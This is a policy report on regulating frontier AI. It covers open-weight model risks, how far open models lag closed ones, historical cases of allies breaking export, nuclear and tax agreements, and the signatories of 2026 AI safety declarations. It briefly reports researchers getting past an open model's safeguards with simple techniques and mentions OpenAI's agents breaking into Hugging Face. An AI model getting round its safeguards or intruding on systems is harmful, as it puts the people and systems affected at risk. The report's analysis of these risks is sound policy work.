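Compute thresholds may also miss important models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. Such a model would cross the EU threshold after about 30 trillion tokens, which is within the usual range for a large model, but would reach the Californian and Korean thresholds only after about 300 trillion. These are rough estimates, because later training by trial and error adds to the total. Even so, Ergo could plausibly fall under the EU's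 strictest duties while no American law requires Amazon to assess the model's risks.

### Three releases

The French developer Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and later released Large 4. The French government had tried in 2023 to keep binding duties off such models. Amazon (2026) included Large 4 in the comparisons it published when it launched Ergo on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Large 4 scored 59.1%, compared with 60.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation, and 71.3% for the newer Opus 5.5. On a set of scientific tasks, Large 4 scored 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%. Amazon ran these tests itself to advertise a rival product, but Large 4 also trailed the best closed models on an independent leaderboard for office automation.

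Mistral's announcement of Large 3 reported performance results but no tests of biological or cyber misuse. Under the EU code that Mistral signed, a developer reports its safety work on systemic-risk models to the AI Office and does not have to publish the full report. The French state has backed Mistral as an investor and a customer. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, joined the €1.7 billion funding round that ASML led in September 2025, and the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the company a few months later.

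South Korea gave more direct support. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams and offered them chips and data to build "sovereign" models, meaning models that Korean organisations train and control. One team, LG AI Research, published K-EXAONE around the start of 2026. The model ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scoring 32 points when the best closed models scored about 50.

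LG's technical report described safety tests across 226 areas of risk, some specific to Korean society. The tests measured how the model answered as released. A government would learn more about the danger of publishing the model from a test of what an attacker could get from it after retraining. The report also put training compute at about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly one sixty-fifth of the threshold in Korea's law.

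OpenAI tested the risks of gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, by retraining the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Outside experts reviewed the method. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk, and it was only marginally better at biology than existing open models, several of them Chinese. On ordinary reasoning tests, gpt-oss-120b roughly matched o4-mini, a small closed model that OpenAI had launched four months earlier. OpenAI received no direct subsidy for gpt-oss-120b, though the White House had encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan the month before the release.

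The developer without a subsidy therefore published the most useful misuse test of the three. Governments could get such tests from subsidized developers without passing a law. As a condition of providing chips or buying a stake, a ministry can require a developer to run an OpenAI-style retraining test and publish the results before releasing the weights.

### The case for openness

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated irreversible release separately from the power to halt a deployment, which makes sense because a regulator that could only halt deployments would act too late. The MPs were particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release, and expected such models to spread through the economy. A British law on releases from Britain would not address that concern, but Parliament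 could set conditions for companies that host the models in British data centres.

Open weights let independent researchers study and stress-test a model directly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out, and AISI does some safety research that would be impossible without them. Open models also put pressure on prices, though lower prices help attackers too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the Chinese GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

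Independence may be the strongest reason for allied governments to favor open-weight models. The American order that cut allied users off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 could not have stopped them from running a model they had already downloaded. This is true of Chinese and American open models too, so a country doesn't need its own developer just to keep a model running. It needs one if foreign developers stop publishing new versions, and that is the better argument for supporting Mistral or LG. Even with these developers, France and Korea still depend on American chip designs.

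Some American writers want the United States to compete with China in open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants safer American open models to be a national priority. Such models could serve hospitals and software firms well, but they would not stop a criminal from choosing the model with the weakest safeguards.

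### What would allied restraint achieve?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an allied government can reasonably ask what it would gain by restricting its own developers. That depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By Raschka's measure, it was 93 days behind the first closed model on public sale to reach its score. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind by the same measure. Developers may have reached the same scores sooner with private models, so the true gaps could be longer.

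Other measures give somewhat longer gaps, especially for hacking.

| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | December 2026 | About 3 months |

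The research group's figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the details of the October result come from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The measures use different tests, so they don't show a steady trend. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a popular chart to show the gap closing on 3 December 2026, then checked 18 benchmarks and found a flat lag of just under five months. The gap did not close on the projected date.

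These figures suggest that withholding Ergo or Mistral Large 4 would do little for safety today. An attacker who couldn't get either would download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger on most of the tests Amazon published. But a model that is weaker overall can still be unusually good at one dangerous task, so governments would have to test for dangerous tasks separately.

Withholding weights matters much more for models that are more capable than every open one. If Anthropic published the weights of its latest model, the gap between open and closed models would fall to zero. The leading American laboratories already keep their best models closed, mainly for their own reasons, and no federal law requires them to. A rule against publishing their weights would keep such models closed even if a laboratory changed its mind or a government paid a national developer to catch up and publish.

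Even then, restraint would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but The Decoder reported that British and American government testers had also found that the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi K3, did not block hacking tasks.

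Five months is valuable if defenders use it to find flaws, repair them and get the fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use open models too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But a critic quoted by The Next Web objected that a hospital cannot change its systems as fast as a ransomware gang changes its tactics. Biological weapons are a harder case because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years, so a few months' delay would leave most of that work undone.

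China's choices would affect the delay more than allied countries' choices would. If Chinese developers had kept their recent models closed and Ergo had been the best open model, the gap on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. Allied restraint alone would have left it at 93. But if China restricted its releases, Ergo and its successors would determine the length of the delay, and a single friendly state that let its developers publish could undo much of the gain for everyone.

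A sensible allied rule would therefore apply to models that are substantially more dangerous than the best open model already available, regardless of their training compute. It would not affect most of Mistral's and LG's work. Its weakness is that each new Chinese release would raise the permitted level of danger, so allied developers could lawfully publish a model that would have alarmed their governments a year earlier.

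## Older agreements that friendly states broke: export controls, nuclear sales and the minimum tax

Friendly states have not yet had a binding international agreement on frontier AI, so the best evidence of what happens when such states break agreements comes from other fields. In the early 1980s Japanese and Norwegian companies sold the Soviet Union machines that their governments had agreed to withhold. In the 1970s France and West Germany agreed to sell plants that could help a country make nuclear weapons. In 2025 and 2026 the United States won its own companies an exemption from a global minimum tax.

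### CoCom and the submarine propellers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. By 1987 it had 16 members: Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept secret lists of goods that members were not supposed to sell to communist countries without unanimous consent. No treaty bound them. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, called CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement", under which each government licensed exports, policed its own companies and decided which sales to bring to the committee. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and could not punish anyone.

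Members had evaded the rules before. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France. It sent the case to CoCom, which turned it down because France had never admitted to selling such presses. Investigators found that French exporters had sold them without asking CoCom. Cyril Bath, which had followed the procedure, lost the sale. According to Wrubel, the United States overlooked its allies' evasions until the Toshiba affair because it feared that pressure might break up the committee.

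That affair began with a spy ring in the US Navy, which told Moscow that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. To make quieter propellers, the Soviet Union needed machines that could cut large blades into very precise curves. CoCom banned the sale of milling machines that could move along more than two axes. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation used a small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, to approach Toshiba Machine, which was just over half owned by the Toshiba electronics group. The following year Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided their computer controllers. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines as well.

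Both companies used false papers to obtain export licences. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, but they went to a shipyard. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes each nine-axis machine as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes, yet no Japanese official noticed that the machines didn't match the licence. Engineers from Japan and Norway then made six trips over 18 months to install them.

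Both governments promised to enforce the controls and then barely checked. This was a weaker form of defection, since neither chose to break the rule. Norway had six officials to oversee export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Norway's position was also awkward because the state owned Kongsberg. The companies had less excuse. Lawyers hired by Toshiba to investigate concluded that Toshiba Machine's most senior managers had knowingly authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

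Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow demanded money to keep quiet, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sales from a series of clues. Either way, Western governments apparently knew nothing until about four years after the first contracts, and the public learned of the sales only in the spring of 1987.

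Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. It convicted them only of supplying parts and software after the initial sale, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed.

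By then, the Japanese government had raised the law's maximum prison sentence from three years to five and extended its time limit to five years. It also planned to increase the number of export inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Norway's parliament passed a new export control act in December 1987. The version published by the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) covers technology and services as well as goods.

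The Norwegian police also found that the problem went well beyond this deal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, they found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had supplied the Soviet Union with 140 controllers between 1974 and 1984. Most of the controllers went first to companies in other European countries, which attached them to their own milling equipment and re-exported them.

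Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol and proposed several sanctions bills, which the Reagan administration opposed. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the administration argued that the main problem was weak national export controls and welcomed the changes in Japan and Norway. It also feared that other countries would retaliate or become less willing to work through CoCom. American companies that depended on Toshiba's parts, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Xerox, lobbied against a ban.

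In 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from the parent companies and their subsidiaries for two to five years. The law of August 1988, summarised in the US Code's *Multilateral export control violations* (2012), was milder. It banned imports for three years, and only from Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg's trading company and anyone who had knowingly helped them. The parent companies were barred from US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions. Congress separately stopped military shops from buying Toshiba goods to resell, but later exempted microwave ovens made in the United States.

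The law's provisions for future violations were better designed. If a foreign company broke CoCom controls and substantially strengthened Soviet forces, the president had to impose sanctions on it and its parent. The parent was exempt if it had not knowingly taken part and its home government had an effective export control system. An ally could therefore protect its large companies by hiring enough inspectors and passing adequate penalties.

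Japan and Norway tightened their laws in 1987, months before Congress enacted any sanctions, and Norway published its police report partly to avoid sanctions. The threat of losing American business therefore probably achieved more than the sanctions did. Embarrassment also helped, because both countries depended on the alliance whose navies they had endangered.

The damage from the sales is less clear. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, and American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the machines arrived. CoCom lasted until 1994, when its members dissolved it after the Cold War.

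### Nuclear plants for sale

Two kinds of plant can produce material for a nuclear bomb. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both also have civilian uses, so a government that wants a bomb can say it wants the plant only for generating electricity.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let suppliers export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards (inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency). But it did not forbid the sale of enrichment or reprocessing plants, and its export rules did not mention technology. France had refused to sign the treaty. In March 1974, American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore a common list of controlled exports if they thought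 France would "undercut them" by selling the same items without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

Two months later India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided heavy water, which some reactors need. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". The countries that had done most to promote controls had helped make the test possible, and they now wanted stricter rules for everyone.

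Meanwhile, France and West Germany were expanding their nuclear exports. France was arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. In June 1975, soon after ratifying the NPT, West Germany signed a large agreement with Brazil for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) reports that France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in the late 1960s to 18% in the late 1970s, while West Germany's rose from 7.5% to 20%. Both countries' nuclear industries needed foreign customers, and both countries suspected the Americans of using safety concerns to protect their own market.

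In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium, which alarmed European and Japanese customers. Sarkar argues that the decision pushed France and West Germany to develop their own fuel technology and sell it abroad.

The French and West German nuclear sales broke no treaty. France had not joined the NPT, and West Germany required safeguards, though American officials thought them too loose. But the sales undercut a limit that other suppliers were trying to agree on. They were hard to keep secret because a plant takes years to build and both governments had to approve the deal. By October 1974, American intelligence had reported that France was signing export contracts.

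It was harder to tell why South Korea wanted the French plant. Its acting foreign minister told the American ambassador in September 1975 that the plant was only for study, and refused to cancel it, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2017) show. By then the CIA officer Richard Lawless had found signs of a secret weapons programme.

Kissinger responded with a small, confidential group of suppliers, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first seven members were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The Americans approached Moscow early because the Soviet Union could have defeated an agreement among allies by exporting reactors itself. They needed France even more, since West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it.

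France joined on the condition that the group decide by consensus, meet in private and leave existing contracts alone. At the end of 1975 the members agreed on guidelines under which they should show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, require safeguards on listed exports and consult on sensitive cases. Canada wanted buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspections of all their nuclear facilities. France opposed this, and the Americans did not press the point for fear that France would leave the group.

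The drawback of including France soon became clear. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, the French foreign minister told Kissinger in March 1976 that the reprocessing plant for Pakistan was consistent with the London principles and that he saw no reason not to sign the agreements that week. He may well have been right about the wording, since the guidelines called for restraint without defining it.

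The group therefore left the hardest cases to private pressure, which had mixed results.

| Sale | Outcome |
|---|---|
| French reprocessing plant for South Korea | South Korea gave it up in January 1976 |
| French reprocessing plant for Pakistan | Signed in March 1976; France withdrew in 1978 |
| West German reactors and fuel plants for Brazil | Went ahead, though Brazil completed only a small part |

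Pressure worked fastest on South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, and France also helped, according to a second set of documents from the National Security Archive (2017). France let the Americans persuade South Korea to cancel, so France never had to break its own contract. Historians of the South Korean side add that President Park Chung-hee's government delayed its decision while bargaining for compensation.

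Pakistan was less dependent on the United States and held out. In June 1976 Congress barred American aid to countries that bought or sold reprocessing plants without full-scope safeguards. The ban could hurt Pakistan but hardly France, which did not rely on American aid. Domestic politics had more effect on French policy. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted stricter controls, but his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, supported exports. After Chirac resigned that August, Giscard put nuclear exports under a new council, and in December France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants.

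The announcement apparently left the Pakistani contract in place. *French nuclear decision* (1976), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that France would also guarantee fuel to countries that bought its reactors, so they would not need plants of their own. France pulled out of the Pakistani deal in 1978, after its engineers had reportedly handed over most of the designs.

West Germany conceded less than France did. Its exporters were private companies with support from government ministries, and Sarkar found that the United States had little to offer in return for restraint. France relied on American highly enriched uranium, and its largely state-run industry was easier for a president to control. It was also unclear whether the guidelines covered companies in West Berlin, which the United States, Britain and France still formally occupied. West Germany's agreement with Brazil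 survived American objections, but by 2001 only one of as many as eight planned reactors was in service, mainly because of cost and technical problems.

Cleary also judged the record mixed after comparing American efforts in Iran, South Korea, Pakistan and the West German–Brazilian case. He blamed Washington's failure to put non-proliferation consistently ahead of its other interests, and thought deeper trends usually shaped a country's decision more than American diplomacy did. In South Korea, for example, American diplomats succeeded largely because the country already depended on the United States for its security.

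Stopping Pakistan's reprocessing plant did not prevent the country from building a bomb. While governments argued over reprocessing, Pakistan secretly built a gas centrifuge enrichment plant. The suppliers' list covered centrifuge technology but not ordinary industrial equipment that also had nuclear uses. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need.

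The suppliers stopped meeting in 1978 because they could not agree on full-scope safeguards. They resumed in the early 1990s, after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced, and then adopted the full-scope safeguards rule that France had blocked. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. By then the guidelines had lasted more than 30 years without legal force, but members had repeatedly weakened or delayed them to keep an important state's support.

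### The minimum tax and the American exemption

For decades countries competed for multinational companies by cutting corporate tax. In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories backed a plan, led by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to limit this competition. Large groups, generally those with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros, would pay at least 15% in every country where they operated. Nobody could force a low-tax country to raise its rate, so the plan let other countries collect the difference.

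RSM, an accounting firm, sets out the order in which they may do so:

1. The country where the subsidiary earns the profit may charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may collect the difference under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

Suppose a German group has a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The subsidiary earns 100 million euros and pays 9 million in tax, an effective rate of 9%. At 15% it would owe 15 million, so 6 million is missing. (This leaves out an allowance for payroll and physical assets, which would usually make the amount smaller.)

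The low-tax country keeps the 6 million if it charges a domestic top-up tax; otherwise, Germany collects it under its income inclusion rule. If Germany had no such rule, the other countries that apply the undertaxed profits rule would divide the 6 million in proportion to the group's employees and physical assets in each. If those countries were France and the Netherlands, and France had two-thirds of the employees and assets in the two countries, France would get 4 million and the Netherlands 2 million.

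The group pays 15 million in every case. The low-tax country gains nothing by waiving the 6 million, because another country's treasury collects it instead. This works well against undercutting because the countries that enforce the rule also get the revenue.

The Biden administration had helped negotiate the minimum tax plan, but Congress never enacted it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. This defection was public, so other countries did not have to detect it. The plan's undertaxed profits rule was designed for such a case and allowed other countries to tax the low-taxed profits of American multinationals even if the United States did not.

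For that reason the US government challenged the rule itself. In spring 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the United States argued that its existing law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

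That argument has some merit. The United States has taxed many of its companies' low-taxed foreign profits since 2017, before the OECD plan existed. But it generally pools a company's foreign profits, so high taxes paid in one country can offset low taxes in another. The OECD rules test each country separately. An American group might therefore owe Washington little or nothing on the subsidiary's 100 million if it paid enough tax elsewhere.

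On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 members of its tax forum had agreed to a "side-by-side" package. The package exempts groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026 (EY, 2026). Any country whose tax system meets the criteria can qualify, but only the United States did on the day of the announcement, according to RSM. Countries have to write the exemption into their own rules. The EU has confirmed that the exemption applies there, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

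The exemption is large but incomplete. The accounting firm Grant Thornton notes that it does not cover 2024 or 2025, and that American groups must still file information returns. They also owe domestic top-up taxes. If the subsidiary in the example had an American parent instead of a German one, the outcome would now depend on whether the low-tax country charges such a tax.

| Low-tax country's choice | German parent | American parent, from 2026 |
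|---|---|---|
| Charges a domestic top-up | It collects €6 million | It collects €6 million |
| Charges none | Germany collects €6 million | No other country collects it under the OECD rules, though US tax may apply |

The old incentive to attract companies with low taxes has therefore partly returned. A country that mainly hosts American subsidiaries could drop its top-up tax to attract more of them, but one that also hosts many German or Japanese subsidiaries has a reason to keep the tax, because otherwise the German and Japanese governments would collect the money. Critics quoted by the tax news site Regfollower say the deal favours powerful multinationals and gives up billions in revenue. Supporters can reply that most of the system survived, and that a trade fight with the United States might have destroyed it.

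### What carries over to AI

The CoCom case shows that a large object can be hard to police. A 220-tonne machine passed through Japanese export controls because officials checked the paperwork but not the machine. A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is also hard to hide, but an inspector can't tell from outside whether the developer has tested the model or described its abilities honestly. Governments that rely on what developers declare, as the EU largely does, could be misled in much the same way. Publishing a model's weights is much easier to detect because everyone can see it. Secret use of a model inside a company would be the hardest to find.

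If the Japanese account is right, CoCom learned about the machines from an insider who had attempted blackmail and not been paid. AI companies employ many people who could report a hidden test result or an undeclared model for better reasons. It would be unwise to rely on a blackmailer again, so the gaps in whistleblower protection that MPs found in Britain matter for any international agreement too.

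Nuclear plants were easier to control than AI models because seven countries made most of the essential equipment and could meet in one room. American and Chinese companies develop most of the strongest AI models, which is a similar concentration, but open-weight models are now only months behind. Even in the 1970s, American restraint was not enough, because France and West Germany were catching up. In the Pakistani case, suppliers concentrated on the large plant they could see, while Pakistan put together another route to a bomb from smaller parts. An AI agreement that covered only huge training runs could likewise miss a developer that got a dangerous ability by improving a smaller model. France also could not take back the designs for the Pakistani plant once engineers had handed them over, just as a developer cannot recall published weights.

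The suppliers also included the Soviet Union from the start. Friendly states were the immediate problem, but they had little reason to give up sales that a rival could then make. China is a much bigger player in AI today than the Soviet Union was in nuclear exports, so an agreement that leaves China out would give allied governments an even better excuse to break it.

Dependence on the United States explains more of these outcomes than goodwill does. South Korea relied on American protection and Toshiba on American customers. Most allied governments similarly depend on American models and chips for AI, so American pressure could help hold them to a common rule if Washington wanted one. But after the Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing contracts in 1974, allies built up their own nuclear industries. The order that cut allies off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives them a comparable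 reason to support their own developers, which would leave more states able to defect later.

The minimum tax is closer to the main problem in coordinating AI rules, because the country that left, the United States, was the one the others most needed. The other countries had a rule designed for this situation but chose not to use it against the United States. Similarly, the EU can require tests of American models sold in Europe, but Washington could threaten tariffs until the EU exempts those models.

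American officials might also argue, as they did on tax, that their own system is good enough. Other governments could read American tax law and judge that claim for themselves. The American framework for reviewing frontier models is secret, so governments that exempted American developers on the same grounds would be relying largely on trust.

The domestic top-up tax survived because a country can charge it on business within its borders without Washington's help. A country can also enforce a market-access rule on AI alone, but such a rule has two weaknesses that the tax doesn't. First, an AI developer can delay or withhold a model, while a company with factories and staff in a country can't easily leave to avoid paying 6 million euros. Second, Germany recovers the whole 6 million when it collects the missing tax, but testing a model that the developer's home country didn't test is only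 a partial remedy. It protects German users, but it can't undo an accident during training or stop the developer from releasing the model elsewhere.

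## The cases compared: what governments signed, what they enacted and what changed

The three texts that leaders and companies issued in autumn 2026 create no legal duties, so no government can yet break an agreement on frontier AI the way companies in Japan and Norway broke CoCom's rules. Governments still had to decide whether to sign, and their decisions do not closely match their laws. Singapore signed a demand for mandatory testing but has no law requiring such testing. Japan did not sign that demand when it came out but is now drafting a law with penalties.

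### The September call

The call of 21 September, headed by the leaders of Norway and Finland, contained three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore a new institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

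The leaders used the word "mandatory" in their request to companies, even though companies can't make testing compulsory for their competitors. They asked governments only to develop and coordinate standards, so a prime minister could sign without promising legislation.

The version on the Finnish president's website lists 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the Dutch government's version, so one more may have joined overnight. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. Of the ten states that discussed safety testing at Bletchley in 2023, only Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore signed. The call stayed open for endorsement, but there is no clear public record that any of the missing powers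 has joined since.

### The Paris Call and its two lists

President Macron hosted the second meeting on 9 November with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is more detailed than the September call. Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

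Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. As written, the promise covers activity before release that the EU's AI Act may not cover and that Japan's planned bill seems to leave out. Developers also acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models but did not say what they would do about it.

Other promises require less than they appear to. Signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. In France developers must comply with the AI Act, but Britain has no statutory standard for frontier models. Developers will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which leaves them much discretion. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety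 group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

It is hard to establish who signed because two official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. Late the next morning, Government.nl, the Dutch government's website, published a list of nine states that added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

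The simplest explanation is that the three joined within hours. According to the Canadian page, the text was open to new endorsements and the list was being updated. The Dutch wording is also closer to the French host's, since both include "verification" among the urgent priorities and the Canadian version does not. But the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, the Tokyo developer on the Canadian list, which should still appear if names had only been added. One of the lists may contain a mistake.

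Press reports don't settle the matter. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc still listed six countries. A day later, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Prime Minister Takaichi had asked for more AI safety but had not signed. Both may have relied on the first list. The claims that Japan and Britain declined to sign are therefore unreliable.

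Takaichi joined the meeting online and warned of cyberattacks and loss of control, according to a Jiji Press report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She called international cooperation essential and said Japan aimed to host an AI summit soon. The report doesn't mention a signature.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States is on neither list. Google, Meta and China also did not sign. Whichever list is right, Canada is the only one of the ten Bletchley testing states that signed both the September call as first published and the Paris text.

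### The Dumfries House Principles

No government signed the third text. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that organises policy conferences, then ran confidential discussions among them. The foundation launched the resulting principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes principles of human accountability, "prudence at the frontier" and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports a further principle, that humans should keep responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.

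LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories of the ten principles. Ditchley's announcement names them, along with Amazon, only as companies whose people took part. The difference matters a little, because a participant may have argued against a principle that ended up in the text, and the King mentioned disagreements. The announcement does not include a full list of participants, so it is unclear which large developers stayed away.

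Google took part in the Dumfries talks but did not sign in Paris, where developers made more specific promises. LaCasse thought it unclear whether the principles were binding. Ditchley said they were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and there is no sign of a penalty for ignoring them. The principles provide almost no evidence about which governments will accept common rules.

### Signatures beside laws

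The table gives each government's position in early December 2026.

| | September call | Paris Call | Binding frontier rule | Training-data rule | Latest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Not among first signatories | On the Dutch list only | None in force; bill with penalties in preparation | Broad exception, no opt-out for owners | Stricter for powerful services, looser for many ordinary uses |
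| **Singapore** | Signed | Not listed | None | Commercial analysis allowed with lawful access; contracts can't forbid it | Studying safeguards; no bill |
| **United Kingdom** | Not among first signatories | On the Dutch list only | None | Exception for non-commercial research only | Business secretary rejects a testing law; prime minister wants a global agreement |
| **European Union** | Commission signed | Not listed, though France, Finland and the Netherlands are | AI Act, in force | Commercial mining allowed unless owners opt out | Enforcing duties on models, delaying those on high-risk uses |
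| **United States** | Not among first signatories | Not listed | No federal statute; California has one | No specific exception; courts decide what counts as fair use | More control through a secret review and company promises |

Of the five, only the EU both signed the September call and has a binding frontier AI law. Singapore signed and Japan did not, but Singapore is no further along in legislating. Five cases can't establish a general rule, but they do show that signing is a poor guide to which governments regulate.

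One reason is that signing requires less of a government than legislating does. Prime Minister Wong's signature did not oblige any Singaporean company to do anything, whereas a bill would have forced his government to decide whom to cover, who would do the testing and what to do if a foreign developer withheld its model. Legislating also requires things a summit can't provide, such as parliamentary time and officials who understand the models.

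A government may also avoid signing a text that asks for more than it plans to enact. The September call's main request is a compulsory test before release. Japan's outline contains no such test, and Britain's business secretary has rejected a duty of that kind. The Paris text does not require one, which would make it easier for both governments to sign in November than in September. This is a modest reason to believe the Dutch list, though a similar mismatch evidently did not deter Singapore from signing the September call.

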